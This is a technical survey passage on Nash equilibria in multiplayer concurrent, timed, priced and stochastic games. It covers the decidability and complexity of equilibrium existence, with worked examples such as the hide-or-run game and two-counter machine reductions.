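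If there are more than two players, storing the blame in the state can create new equilibria, because players who see who moved may also be able to tell who deviated. Players should therefore see this record only if they could also see who moved in the original system.

### Reducing the element of surprise

In an ordinary timed game, the player who acts first determines the next configuration alone. Brihaye, Laroussinie and colleagues, in *Timed Concurrent Game Structures*, give the slower players some influence. Each player proposes a delay and a function that says which action they would take at each possible moment. When the shortest delay ends, the game combines the actions that the players' functions prescribe for that moment and looks up the result in a transition table.

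Ties then need no special rule. If two phones transmit at the same time, for example, the table can say that their messages collide.

This can also give the race with guards 0 < x < 1 an equilibrium. Each player chooses "go" or "wait". While 0 < x < 1, a player who goes alone reaches their own goal, and if both go, the game moves to a sink where both lose. At all other times, the game stays where it is. Suppose both players plan to go at every moment. If B proposes a shorter delay, A still goes at that moment, so both lose if B goes and A wins if B waits. The same holds with the players swapped, so neither can gain by deviating, and this is an equilibrium in which both lose.

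These games also have a finite region game, in which a player chooses how many regions to let pass and one action for each region on the way. Brihaye and colleagues prove that these strategies are enough for any objective that depends only on regions, and that strategies in either game can be simulated in the other. They use this to check temporal-logic formulas about what coalitions can force, and explain how to exclude strategies that stop time.

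### Can a player act at an exact moment?

In the race with guards x ≥ 1, A has to act at exactly x = 1. If A's timing is even slightly inexact, B may act first. Chatterjee and colleagues study this problem for two-player zero-sum games. A *limit-robust* strategy has to tolerate some variation in each delay, which may be arbitrarily small, while a *bounded-robust* strategy has to tolerate a fixed amount. They show that some games can be won with exact delays but not with limit-robust strategies, and that others can be won with limit-robust strategies but not with bounded-robust ones.

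The algorithm for limit-robust strategies changes the winning condition so that the player can move only when no clock has a whole-number value. If the same restriction applies to both players in the race, neither can act at x = 1. They can act only in the open region x > 1, where the slower player can always act earlier, so the equilibrium disappears.

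## What happens when payoffs are costs, averages or elapsed time?

A delivery company wants its van to arrive quickly and use little fuel, so its payoff is a number rather than a win or a loss. When k players can only win or lose, there are 2ᵏ possible combinations of payoffs, and an algorithm can guess who loses and check the guess. When payoffs measure fuel or average speed, there may be infinitely many combinations.

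In a timed game, exact durations also matter, and the region game does not record them. Elapsed time can rule out an equilibrium even with a single player. Suppose the player wants to reach a goal as quickly as possible, and the only edge to it has the guard x > 0. Whatever delay the player chooses, half that delay would be faster, so no strategy is best and the game has no Nash equilibrium.

### Long-run averages

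Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games*, study finite concurrent games in which every state gives each player a reward. A player's payoff is the long-run average reward per step. If the average never settles, the payoff is the lowest level it keeps returning to. Players see each other's actions, so they know who deviated.

When payoffs are averages, the other players punish player i by keeping its average as low as possible, rather than by preventing it from winning. The *punishment value* pᵢ(s) is the lowest average they can impose on player i from state s if they use pure strategies and player i replies as well as possible. It can be computed from a turn-based game in which the other players announce their actions first in every round. Both sides of this game have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

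Now take a candidate payoff z = (z₁, …, zₖ). A joint move m in state s is *secure* for z if

pᵢ(Tab(s, (m₋ᵢ, a))) ≤ zᵢ for every player i and every action a of player i.

A move is secure for a payoff z if no player who deviates from it can guarantee more than their payoff in z. Let G(z) be the graph that contains only the edges produced by secure moves. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that the game has a pure equilibrium with payoff z exactly when G(z) has an infinite path with payoff z from the starting state.

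For example, A and B share a machine that works for one of them in each round. That player gets 1 and the other gets 0. A third player, C, always gets 0 and decides whose turn is next. A and B can each quit in any round, after which A gets 1/3 and B gets 1/4 in every round. C can punish a player by giving them no turns, but that player can quit, so the punishment values are 1/3 for A and 1/4 for B. If the machine works for A in a fraction p of the rounds, the play is an equilibrium outcome exactly when p ≥ 1/3 and 1 − p ≥ 1/4, which means p can be anything from 1/3 to 3/4.

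There are infinitely many equilibrium payoffs here, but they all give the same graph G(z). The graph changes only when some zᵢ crosses a punishment value. With n states, the algorithm therefore needs to consider at most n + 1 thresholds per player, namely the player's lower bound in the constraint and the punishment values above it. It guesses one threshold for each player and the punishing strategies. If a guessed punishment is weaker than it could be, the algorithm may reject that guess, but it never wrongly accepts a game. It then uses a linear programme to look in polynomial time for a path whose averages lie between the thresholds and the upper bounds.

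The constrained problem is therefore in NP, and Ummels and Wojtczak show that it is NP-complete, even for turn-based games with rewards 0 and 1. The plain existence problem is NP-complete when moves are simultaneous. If only terminal states, which the token can never leave, have non-zero rewards, the constrained problem takes polynomial time. A pure strategy profile then gives the players either 0 each or the rewards of one terminal state, so there are few payoffs to try. These results require pure strategies, since the problem is undecidable for randomised ones.

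### Prices on the way to a goal

*Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Priced Games*, by Klimoš, Larsen and colleagues, studies finite concurrent games without clocks, in which every transition has a non-negative whole-number price for each player. A player's cost is the sum of their prices until they reach their own goal, so unlike a long-run average, it depends on the beginning of the play. Each player wants to minimise this cost, which is infinite if they never reach their goal. Strategies are pure and can depend on all past actions.

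In one example, player 1 first chooses "high", "medium" or "low", with respective costs of 7, 5 or 3 for player 1 and 1, 2 or 3 for player 2. Player 2 then adds either 1 or 4 to player 1's cost, at no cost to itself, and both players reach their goal.

| Player 1's choice | Player 2's charge | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 | Equilibrium outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 1 | 8 | 1 | no |
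| high | 4 | 11 | 1 | no |
| medium | 1 | 6 | 2 | yes |
| medium | 4 | 9 | 2 | no |
| low | 1 | 4 | 3 | yes |
| low | 4 | 7 | 3 | yes |

Player 1 can always keep their cost to at most 7 by choosing "low", so no equilibrium gives player 1 a higher cost. Player 2 can enforce any smaller cost in the table by threatening to charge 4 after every other choice.

The general method uses two numbers. The punishment value is now the highest cost that the coalition can impose on a player from a given state. The *temptation value* is the lowest cost a player can secure by deviating immediately, given the others' next actions and their punishment afterwards. It is the minimum, over the player's own actions, of the price plus the punishment value of the next state. The punishment value is the maximum of the temptation values over the others' actions. An algorithm starts with punishment values of 0 at the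 player's goals and infinity elsewhere, then applies these two rules until the values stop changing. With n states, this takes at most n rounds.

To check a candidate play, Klimoš and colleagues give every player a budget. At each step, they lower the budget to the temptation value if that is smaller, then subtract the price. The play fails if a player's budget becomes negative before that player arrives. A player who never arrives must keep an infinite budget, meaning that no deviation would have led to a finite cost.

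Budgets can be very large, so there may be exponentially many combinations of states and budgets. But a larger budget is never a disadvantage, so we can remove detours from a play. With k players, a lasso of length at most (k + 2) · n is enough, and the constrained problem is again NP-complete.

Deciding whether there is an equilibrium that meets a given constraint on the players' costs is NP-hard even for two players who take turns, whereas the same problem for plain reachability games takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players. The proof uses the *subset sum* problem of deciding whether some of the given numbers add up to a target. For example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 8, player 1 adds each number to either their own cost or player 2's. At the end, player 2 can add 15 to player 1's cost and threatens to do so unless that cost is exactly 8. The constraint is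 that player 1's cost is at most 8 and player 2's is at most 7. The numbers add up to 15, so the costs must be exactly 8 and 7. An equilibrium that meets the constraint exists because 3 + 5 = 8.

### Goals that count visits

In both models, an algorithm can compress the numbers into a few thresholds. This becomes impossible when a goal compares how often the token has visited different states. Bouyer and colleagues prove that the existence and constrained existence problems are both undecidable for goals written in *Presburger arithmetic*, the logic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Their proof uses goals of the form "the play visits S and T equally often, and finitely often".

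They encode a *two-counter machine*, a program with two counters that hold non-negative integers. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or tests whether it is 0 and jumps to another instruction depending on the result. Such machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it eventually halts.

The game has players B, A₁ and A₂. The value of counter 1 is the number of visits to a set S₁ minus the number of visits to a set T₁, and counter 2 works the same way with S₂ and T₂. B wants to reach the halting state. A₁ wants equally many visits to S₁ and T₁, and A₂ wants the same for S₂ and T₂. Bouyer and colleagues arrange for both counters to be positive when the machine halts, so A₁ and A₂ lose whenever B wins.

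The tests for 0 are the hard part, because the token's position does not reveal the counters' values. B has to say whether the counter is 0, and the counter's owner can punish a lie. Suppose B is testing counter 1.

- If B says "not zero", A₁ may divert the token to a sink. The visit counts then stay as they are, so A₁ wins if the counter is 0.
- If B says "zero", A₁ may divert the token to a state in S₁ or one in T₁, stay there for as many steps as needed, and then move to a sink.

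| | The counter is 0 | The counter is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **B says "zero"** | Diverting adds a visit on one side only, so A₁ still loses | A₁ visits T₁ three times and wins |
| **B says "not zero"** | A₁ goes to the sink and wins | A₁ loses in the sink |

Suppose the machine halts. If B always tells the truth and the others never divert the token, B wins, and neither A₁ nor A₂ can gain by deviating. Conversely, in any equilibrium where B wins and the others lose, B tells the truth at every test, since otherwise the owner of the counter would divert the token. The play then follows the machine's actual run until it halts. So the game has such an equilibrium if and only if the machine halts.

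The suspect game still describes the equilibria, because its correspondence theorem holds for any preferences. But no algorithm can solve every suspect game of this kind, and there is no computable bound on how long an equilibrium play may need to reach the halting state.

A single player controls each state in this construction, so the result does not depend on simultaneous moves. Bouyer and colleagues also adapt the construction to two players with opposite goals, then add the matching-pennies gadget at the start to extend the result to the plain existence problem.

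Other goals that track a running total cause similar difficulties. In an *energy game*, each player has a reserve that rises and falls, and must keep it from dropping below zero. Brice proves that the constrained problem is undecidable for these games, although an algorithm can eventually confirm every "yes" answer. In a *discounted-sum game*, later rewards count for less, and an algorithm can eventually confirm every "no" answer. An algorithm that settled both "yes" and "no" cases would also have to solve the *target discounted-sum problem*, which asks whether a sequence made up of two given rewards, repeated in any order, can have a discounted total exactly equal to a given number. Brice calls the decidability of that problem a long-standing open question.

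### Costs in timed games

Clocks can store counters too. Krishna and Mishra, in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Timed Games with Reachability Objectives*, state an undecidability theorem for a narrow class of games:

- there are two players and three clocks;
- the game is turn-based, so the owner of a location chooses both the delay and the edge;
- each player has a cost that works like a stopwatch, running in some locations and standing still in others;
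- a strategy depends only on the current location, the clock values and the costs so far;
- both players want to reach a target location, each at the lowest cost to themselves.

By the theorem, no algorithm can decide whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium in which player 1's cost is below a given bound.

The construction stores counters c₁ and c₂ in one clock value, 1/(2^c₁ · 3^c₂). To add 1 to c₁, player 1 has to halve this value by waiting for the right time. Player 2 can then check the result. If the old value is u and the new one is v, one check gives player 1 a cost of 3(u − 2v + 2) and player 2 a cost of 3(2v − u + 2), and another check swaps these costs. Exact halving gives both players a cost of 6. If player 1 turns 0.5 into 0.2 instead of 0.25, the first check gives player 1 a cost of 6.3 and player 2 a cost of 5.7.

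Player 1 can also stop the simulation after an instruction, which gives player 1 a cost of 5 + 1/2^(c₁+c₂+1) and player 2 a cost of 6. Player 1 therefore wants to stop when the sum of the counters is as high as possible. If the machine goes through finitely many configurations, there is a best moment to stop, and the game has an equilibrium in which player 1's cost is less than 6. If it goes through infinitely many, Krishna and Mishra argue that player 1 can always lower this cost by waiting longer, so no such equilibrium exists. Whether a machine goes through finitely many configurations is undecidable.

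The argument for infinitely many configurations works only if player 2 lets a correct simulation continue. Player 2 could instead plan to check every increment after the first, whether or not it is correct. Player 1's cost would then be at least 6 if the play went on, but only 5.25 if player 1 stopped after the first increment. Player 2's cost is 6 either way, so stopping there, combined with player 2's plan, is an equilibrium in which player 1's cost is less than 6, whatever the machine does later. The construction therefore does not prove the theorem, though the theorem may still be true.

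#### Evidence from two-player games

Results are firmer for *weighted timed games*, which are turn-based and have two players with opposite interests. Min tries to reach a goal at the lowest possible cost, and Max tries to keep Min from the goal or raise the cost. Every location has a cost per unit of time, and every edge has a fixed cost. The *value* is the lowest cost that Min can guarantee, or get arbitrarily close to guaranteeing.

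According to Vialard and Ouaknine (2026), in *Approximating the Value of Time-Bounded Weighted Timed Games*, Bouyer, Jaziri and Markey proved in 2015 that it is undecidable whether the value of a weighted timed game with three or more clocks is at most a given number. The problem was already known to be decidable for one clock. Guilmant, Ouaknine and Vialard (2025), in *(Un)Decidability of Two-Clock Weighted Timed Games*, showed that it is undecidable for two clocks, even if no cost is negative and every play has to end within a fixed time.

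Some restrictions help. A game is *almost divergent* if, roughly, going round a cycle costs either exactly 0 or at least 1 in absolute value, so tiny costs cannot accumulate over repeated cycles. *Deciding the Value of Two-Clock Almost Non-Zeno Weighted Timed Games* (Vialard, 2025) gives another decidable class with two clocks.

| Type of game | Exact value | Value to any given precision |
|---|---|---|
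| One clock | decidable | decidable |
| Two clocks, almost divergent | decidable in triply exponential time | decidable |
| Three or more clocks, almost divergent | undecidable | decidable |
| Two or more clocks, limited total time | undecidable | decidable in quadruply exponential time |
| No restriction | undecidable | undecidable |

The result for limited total time comes from Vialard and Ouaknine. Their algorithm computes the best cost that Min can guarantee within one move, then within two moves, and so on. In the finite priced games above, the result of a similar calculation stops changing after at most n rounds, but with clocks it may never stop changing. Vialard and Ouaknine show that if total time is limited, a small change in the clocks changes the value only slightly. They use this to calculate how many rounds are enough for a given precision.

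These results affect equilibria because, in a game with opposite interests, the cost in any Nash equilibrium equals the value. If the cost were higher, Min could improve by switching strategy, and if it were lower, Max could. But an equilibrium may not exist. In the example with the guard x > 0, the value is 0 and no strategy achieves it. The undecidability of the value therefore does not immediately carry over to the constrained existence problem.

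In an *ε-equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. If the value is finite, an ε-equilibrium exists for every ε > 0, and its cost is within ε of the value. No algorithm can compute the cost of such an equilibrium for every game and every ε, because it could then approximate the value, which is impossible in general.

### Sharing roads and links

Avni, Guha and Kupferman's *Timed Network Games with Clocks* (2018) studies costs that depend on congestion. Each player travels through a network from a source to a target, and clocks determine when a player may use an edge, as in a timed automaton. The cost per unit of time at a vertex depends on how many players are there. It may rise with the number of players, as in a traffic jam, or fall, as when companies split the rent of a link. If this rate is always 1, a player's total cost is their travel time.

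Each player chooses a route and a timetable in advance and doesn't react to the others, so there are no threats or suspects, and equilibria exist for another reason. For example, two vans each need 10 minutes in a tunnel that closes after 20 minutes. A van's cost is 1 per minute when it is alone in the tunnel and 3 per minute when both are inside, and waiting outside is free. If they overlap for t minutes, each has a cost of 10 + 2t. In one equilibrium, one van enters immediately and the other waits 10 minutes, so each has a cost of 10.

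A general argument, which Robert Rosenthal published in 1973 for games without time, uses a number called the *potential*. Each place contributes to it at each minute the price for one player, plus the price for two players, and so on up to the number of players present. In the tunnel, a minute with one van contributes 1 and a minute with both contributes 1 + 3 = 4, so the total is 20 + 2t. When one player changes plan, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. If players can move only at whole minutes and must arrive by a deadline, there are finitely many combinations of plans, so at least one has the lowest potential. That combination is an equilibrium, because any player who could save money by changing plan would lower the potential further.

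Travellers can use threats again when they can see where the others are and change route. Goeminne, Markey and Sankur study this case in *Non-blind Strategies in Timed Network Congestion Games* (2022), where time passes in whole steps and edges are open only at certain times. They show that exponential space is enough to find equilibria that satisfy a constraint on the travellers' total cost, including the best and worst equilibria.

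## What do randomised strategies change?

All the equilibria so far used pure strategies. If players may randomise, matching pennies has an equilibrium too, but the constrained existence problem becomes undecidable, even for three players who each either win or lose.

With randomised strategies, each player independently draws an action from a probability distribution that may depend on the history. A strategy profile then determines a probability distribution over plays instead of a single play. Each player's payoff becomes an expected value, which is the probability of winning if the player can only win or lose. The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not change.

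If the arena has no cycles apart from its final states, an equilibrium always exists. Ummels and Wojtczak point out that this follows from Nash's theorem. The theorem does not cover games that can go on forever.

### The hide-or-run game

A runner is hiding from a shooter who has one bullet. In each round she hides or runs for home, and at the same moment he waits or shoots. The game, like the earlier snowball fight, comes from de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman.

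| | Shooter waits | Shooter shoots |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner hides** | they play another round | the bullet misses and the runner gets home |
| **Runner runs** | the runner gets home | the bullet hits the runner |

The runner wins if she gets home, and the shooter wins if she never does.

Suppose she runs with probability ε in every round. If the shooter fires in some round, she is hiding with probability 1 − ε, and then she wins. If he never fires, she eventually runs with probability 1 and gets home. She therefore wins with probability at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01 that is at least 99%, but she needs 100 rounds on average if he never fires.

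No strategy of the runner wins with probability 1 against every shooter. To prove this, we consider what an arbitrary strategy does while she has only hidden and he has only waited.

- If she never runs, the shooter can wait forever and she never gets home.
- Otherwise, there is a first round in which she runs with some probability p > 0. The shooter can wait until that round and then fire, which hits her with probability p.

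The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. If the runner won with probability 1 − δ for some δ > 0, she could do better by running with a fixed probability between 0 and δ in each round. So in an equilibrium she would have to win with probability 1. But the argument above gives the shooter a strategy that wins with positive probability, so he would gain by switching to it.

The runner can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the *value* of the game for her is 1, but no strategy achieves it. *Playing (Almost-)Optimally in Concurrent Büchi and co-Büchi Games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2022) explains that two-player zero-sum concurrent games always have a value, by a theorem of Martin, but that for most ω-regular objectives a player may have no optimal strategy. In turn-based parity games, by contrast, both players have optimal strategies that are pure and depend only on the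 current state. According to *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015), when one player wants to reach a target and the other wants to prevent it, a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both strategies are optimal.

Approximate equilibria do exist here. If the runner runs with probability ε in each round, she wins with probability at least 1 − ε whatever the shooter does, so she can gain at most ε by switching strategies. The shooter wins with probability at most ε, so he can't gain more than ε by switching either. Her strategy therefore forms an ε-equilibrium with any strategy of his.

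#### Who wins if nobody acts?

The result depends on the shooter winning if play never ends. If he wins only by hitting the runner, both players lose an endless play, and the game has an equilibrium in which she always hides and he fires at once. She wins, and he would still lose if he waited.

Bouyer, Markey and Stan (2014) used this observation in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Terminal-Reward Games* to correct earlier papers, which had claimed that a version with no negative payoffs has no equilibrium. The correction reopened the question of whether every two-player game without chance moves has an exact equilibrium if both players have reachability objectives. Hansen and Raskin (2019) still listed this question as open in *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium*.

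### What always exists?

If every player has a safety objective and the game has finitely many states and actions, an exact equilibrium always exists. Secchi and Sudderth (2002) proved this in *Stay-in-a-set games* for any number of players, even when chance influences the next state. Hansen and Raskin note that the players need only bounded memory, to record who has already lost. The players cannot always do without memory, since Hansen and Raskin also give a two-player turn-based game with chance moves that has no equilibrium in *stationary* strategies, which depend only on the current state. Hide-or-run does not contradict the theorem, because the runner has a reachability objective.

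*On Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdzinski, 2004) states that games with reachability objectives have an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0 and any number of players. Bouyer and colleagues cite the result for stationary strategies. But Hansen and Raskin report a three-player reachability game without chance moves that has no stationary ε-equilibrium. The stationary version and this counterexample cannot both be right, so with three or more players any general guarantee has to allow strategies with memory.

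Ummels and Wojtczak cite a theorem, published by Nicolas Vieille in 2000, that every two-player game with long-run average payoffs has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. In 2011, they called the case of more players an important open question. Two-player games with parity objectives, which include Büchi objectives, also always have an ε-equilibrium, but not always an exact one. An algorithm can find the payoffs of these ε-equilibria by solving two simpler problems, one about zero-sum parity games and one about ε-equilibria with reachability objectives.

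### Why the suspect game stops working

The suspect game compares each transition with the one joint move that the plan prescribes. A randomised plan does not prescribe a single joint move, which causes two problems.

Suppose the plan tells player A to choose left or right by flipping a fair coin in every round, but A would gain by always going left. As with Alice and Bob's coin reports, the other players can't tell from any single move that A is deviating.

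A move that follows the plan can also look like a deviation. Suppose the plan has A sound an alarm with probability 1/1,000, and B could also sound it but never should. If the players see only states, they cannot tell whether A sounded the alarm as planned or B deviated. If they punish B whenever it sounds, B's expected payoff falls even when nobody deviates.

The suspect game also evaluates each play separately, according to whether a remaining suspect prefers it to the agreed one. With randomised strategies, players compare averages over many plays, so a player who loses in one play may still be content with the average.

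A game modelled on an example from Ummels and Wojtczak shows how much randomisation can matter. Player 1 can leave with a payoff of 1 or pass the turn to player 2, who has the same choice. If both pass, player 0 gets 1 and chooses which of them gets 2 and which gets nothing. If either leaves, player 0 gets nothing.

If player 0 plays a pure strategy, whichever of players 1 and 2 would get nothing prefers to leave, so player 0 never gets a positive payoff in a pure equilibrium. If player 0 tosses a fair coin, players 1 and 2 each expect 1 and are exactly indifferent between staying and leaving. Both can then stay, and player 0 gets 1, even though the game is turn-based with perfect information. A slightly biased coin would make one of them leave. The undecidability proofs use this sensitivity to exact probabilities.

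Bouyer and colleagues prove that when players use randomised strategies, it is still enough to check deviations to pure strategies, provided that rewards come only from terminal states and are never negative.

### Probabilities that count

Ummels and Wojtczak (2009), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, first proved that no algorithm can decide whether a turn-based game with chance moves has a pure equilibrium in which player 0 wins with probability 1. They left the problem for randomised strategies open, and in their 2011 paper they showed that randomised strategies cause undecidability even without chance moves.

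The game in the 2011 proof has 14 players who take turns. Payoffs come only from terminal states, and a play that never ends gives every player 0. The game simulates a two-counter machine by storing a counter with value i as the probability 2⁻ⁱ.

| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability c | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

At each step, player 0 has to make a random choice with probability c. Player 0 must halve c for the next step to add 1 to the counter, or double c to subtract 1. The branch for "the counter is 0" requires c = 1. The counter cannot go below 0, because c would have to be 2.

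For each counter, two other players check player 0's arithmetic. Player A gains if c becomes too large, and player B gains if it becomes too small. Either can leave the game at certain points with a payoff of 1, which gives player 0 a payoff of −1. If nobody leaves, the expected payoffs of A and B add up to 2. If one expects more than 1, the other expects less and leaves, so both stay only if each expects exactly 1.

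This forces player 0 to calculate correctly. Let c be the probability now and c′ the probability at the next step, after an instruction to add 1. The part of A's expected payoff that comes from these two steps is

¼ · (2c + 3(1 − c)) + ⅛ · 4c′ = ¾ − c/4 + c′/2.

The game continues beyond the two steps with probability ¼, and A's expected payoff is then 1 again, which contributes another ¼. The total is 1 exactly when c′ = c/2.

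Additional players use the same kind of threat to make player 0 toss fair coins elsewhere, and player 1 chooses the next instruction. The game has an equilibrium in which player 0 gets at least 0 if and only if the machine runs forever. No algorithm can confirm every case in which such an equilibrium exists, so the problem is undecidable.

#### Three players are enough

With randomised strategies, no algorithm can decide whether a concurrent game has an equilibrium in which player 0 wins with probability 1. Bouyer, Markey and Stan prove this for games with only three players, who see only the states and win or lose depending on the terminal state that the token reaches.

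The construction first uses larger payoffs and stores the counters in the payoffs of players 1 and 2, which always add up to 8. At several points either of these players can stop the game, and player 0 then loses. Player 0 must therefore randomise so that neither wants to stop. One gadget performs multiplication. If the rest of the game has an equilibrium with payoffs 4 + x and 4 − x for players 1 and 2, the game with the gadget in front has one with payoffs 4 + kx and 4 − kx, where k can be 1, 2 or 3. Another gadget compares two such payoffs and has a suitable equilibrium only if they match. Multiplying by 2 and 3 allows one number to hold both counters, as one clock value did in the timed games with costs.

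The last step replaces the larger payoffs with wins and losses. For example, to give player 1 a payoff of 5 out of 8, players 1 and 2 each pick a number from 0 to 7 at the same time. Player 1 wins if their number minus player 2's, modulo 8, is less than 5. If either player picks uniformly at random, player 1 wins with probability 5/8 whatever the other does, so the simultaneous choices can replace a random draw.

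#### From the constrained problem to plain existence

With pure strategies, the matching-pennies gadget reduces deciding whether an equilibrium with a required payoff exists to deciding whether any equilibrium exists. The gadget fails with randomised strategies because matching pennies has a randomised equilibrium, but hide-or-run can replace matching pennies.

Let G be a game in which player 0 can get at most 1. Suppose player 0 first chooses between playing G and playing hide-or-run as the runner, where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If player 0 would get less than 1 in G, they can do better as the runner by choosing a small enough ε. But no equilibrium can lead into hide-or-run, because the strategies from there on would have to form an equilibrium of hide-or-run, which has none. The combined game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when G has one in which player 0 gets 1.

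| Game with randomised strategies | Players | Constrained existence | Plain existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based, terminal rewards | 14 | undecidable | always yes |
| Turn-based, terminal rewards 0 or 1 | any number | polynomial time, if one player has to win with probability 1 | always yes |
| Simultaneous moves, terminal rewards 0 or 1 | 3 | undecidable | left open in 2014 |
| Simultaneous moves, terminal rewards −1, 0 or 1 | 3 | undecidable | undecidable |
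| Simultaneous moves, safety objectives | 3 | undecidable | always yes |

The first row comes from Ummels and Wojtczak, and the others from Bouyer and colleagues, who use known results for the second row and for existence with safety objectives. Bouyer and colleagues also prove that the constrained problem remains undecidable for three players if the constraint is a lower bound on the sum of all payoffs. They left the constrained problem open for two players.

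### Stationary strategies

A player with a stationary strategy chooses actions with the same probabilities whenever the token is in the same state. Restricting players to such strategies makes the problem decidable, because finitely many numbers describe a profile. Ummels and Wojtczak translate the problem into a system of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers.

1. One unknown stands for the probability of each action of each player in each state. These unknowns are at least 0 and add up to 1 for each player and state.
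2. Equations define each player's expected payoff z from each state.
3. For each player and state, an unknown v bounds what that player could get by deviating. Whatever action the player takes, v must be at least the expected v of the next state.
4. At the start, v is at most z for every player, and z lies within the required bounds.

Step 3 works because a deviator's opponents never change their probabilities, so the deviator is in effect the only player in a game with random moves. Long-run averages need some further unknowns. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is a problem in the *existential theory of the reals*, which known algorithms solve in polynomial space. The same method works for any fixed amount of memory.

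The exact problem is hard because the probabilities can be irrational. In one of Ummels and Wojtczak's gadgets, player 0 repeatedly decides whether to continue or end the game, while two other players can leave with a payoff of 1. For one choice of rewards, they stay only if player 0 continues with probability x, where x²/2 − 2x + 1 ≥ 0. The largest such x is 2 − √2, about 0.586, which gives player 1 a payoff of √½.

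Ummels and Wojtczak join several gadgets to reduce the *square root sum* problem to the search for a stationary equilibrium. This problem is to decide, for given whole numbers d₁, …, dₙ and k, whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ is at least k, which is difficult because the two sides may be extremely close. Its exact complexity had been open since the 1970s when Ummels and Wojtczak wrote. According to Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini (2025), in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*, Hansen and Sølvsten showed in 2020 that the constrained problem for stationary equilibria is as hard as the existential theory of the reals.

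#### Approximating a stationary equilibrium

Asadi and colleagues study an approximate version of the problem for turn-based games with chance moves. If the game has a stationary equilibrium that meets the constraint, the algorithm must find a stationary ε-equilibrium that meets it up to an error of ε. If no such approximate equilibrium exists, the algorithm must answer "no". If only an approximate one exists, either answer is acceptable.

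Asadi and colleagues first show that if an exact equilibrium exists, there is one whose non-zero probabilities are no smaller than doubly exponentially small. In an example with five players, an exact equilibrium needs probabilities this small. Written in binary, the number 2^(−2²⁰) takes over a million digits. A floating-point number stores only the leading digits and the exponent, and the exponent's magnitude, 1,048,576, fits in 21 bits. Asadi and colleagues prove that rounding the probabilities to floating-point numbers changes the expected payoffs only slightly.

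The algorithm can therefore guess a profile of polynomial size and call an NP solver once per player to check whether that player could gain more than ε by deviating. This puts the search problem in FNPᴺᴾ, the class of problems whose solutions a polynomial-time algorithm can guess and then check using an NP solver. The decision version is NP-hard.

Stationary strategies rule out threats that depend on the past. Ummels and Wojtczak give a turn-based game in which player 0 must move right if player 1 has deviated and left if player 2 has. A pure equilibrium with memory gives player 0 a payoff of 1, but no stationary equilibrium gives player 0 a positive payoff. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, add that a robot with a stationary strategy would have to act the same way every time it returned to a place.

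### Games that have to end

In hide-or-run, the players can keep a play going forever. *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016) traces the negative results for terminal rewards to this ability and redefines equilibrium so that a player who deviates cannot carry out a new strategy exactly. Such equilibria always exist, and an algorithm can find one in polynomial space.

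Henzinger and Thejaswini instead restrict the games to *stopping games*, in which the token reaches a terminal state with probability 1 whatever strategies the players use. Chance can influence each move, and the players may randomise and remember the full history of play. The constrained problem is still undecidable. Ummels and Wojtczak had already proved it undecidable for 10-player turn-based games with chance moves, and Henzinger and Thejaswini observe that the game in that proof is a stopping game.

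The approximate problem, with the same gap between "yes" and "no" as before, is decidable. Simulating a counter machine requires exact probabilities such as 2⁻ⁱ for every i, but in a game that is bound to end, a small error late in the play hardly changes any player's expected payoff. The algorithm has three parts.

1. **Cut off the future.** Let N be the number of non-terminal states and p the smallest positive transition probability. The chance that the game is still running after kN moves is at most (1 − p^N)^k. With three states and p = 1/2, it is below 1% after 105 moves. The players can therefore follow an equilibrium for a limited time and then switch to stationary strategies, and nobody's payoff changes much.
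2. **Summarise each profile.** Two numbers per player are enough, namely the player's expected payoff and the most they could get by deviating. The profile is an ε-equilibrium exactly when the second number never exceeds the first by more than ε.
3. **Round and work backwards.** The algorithm divides the space of summaries into small cubes. For each state, it first finds the cubes that contain the summary of some stationary profile. It then adds one round at a time, by checking which cubes the players can reach with some choice of probabilities now and an already known summary afterwards. The cubes must be small enough for the rounding errors of all rounds together to stay below ε.

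The running time is exponential in the size of the game but polynomial in the number of digits of ε. The problem is PSPACE-hard, even in turn-based games, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely. The method also finds approximate pure equilibria if the probabilities in the third step can only be 0 or 1. Earlier approximation algorithms for the constrained problem covered only stationary strategies.

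#### Optimists and pessimists

Henzinger and Thejaswini also study a type of equilibrium for which an exact algorithm exists. In an *extreme risk-sensitive equilibrium*, a pessimist judges a profile by the lowest payoff it gives them with positive probability, and an optimist by the highest. A lottery that pays 0 with probability 1/1,000 and 100 otherwise is worth 0 to a pessimist and 100 to an optimist. Only the set of possible outcomes matters, so the players cannot store a counter's value in a probability.

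Brice proved that the constrained problem for these equilibria is NP-complete in turn-based games with chance moves, and P-complete if all players are optimists. Henzinger and Thejaswini later proved that the problem is also NP-complete in stopping games with simultaneous moves.

One example shows why the players need both memory and randomness. Two pessimists, A and B, each pick heads, tails or "stop" in every round.

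- If one picks heads and the other tails, the game ends and both get 2.
- If both pick heads, then with probability 1/2 the game ends with 1 for A and 2 for B, and otherwise they play again.
- If both pick tails, the same happens with the payoffs swapped.
- If anybody picks "stop", both get 0.

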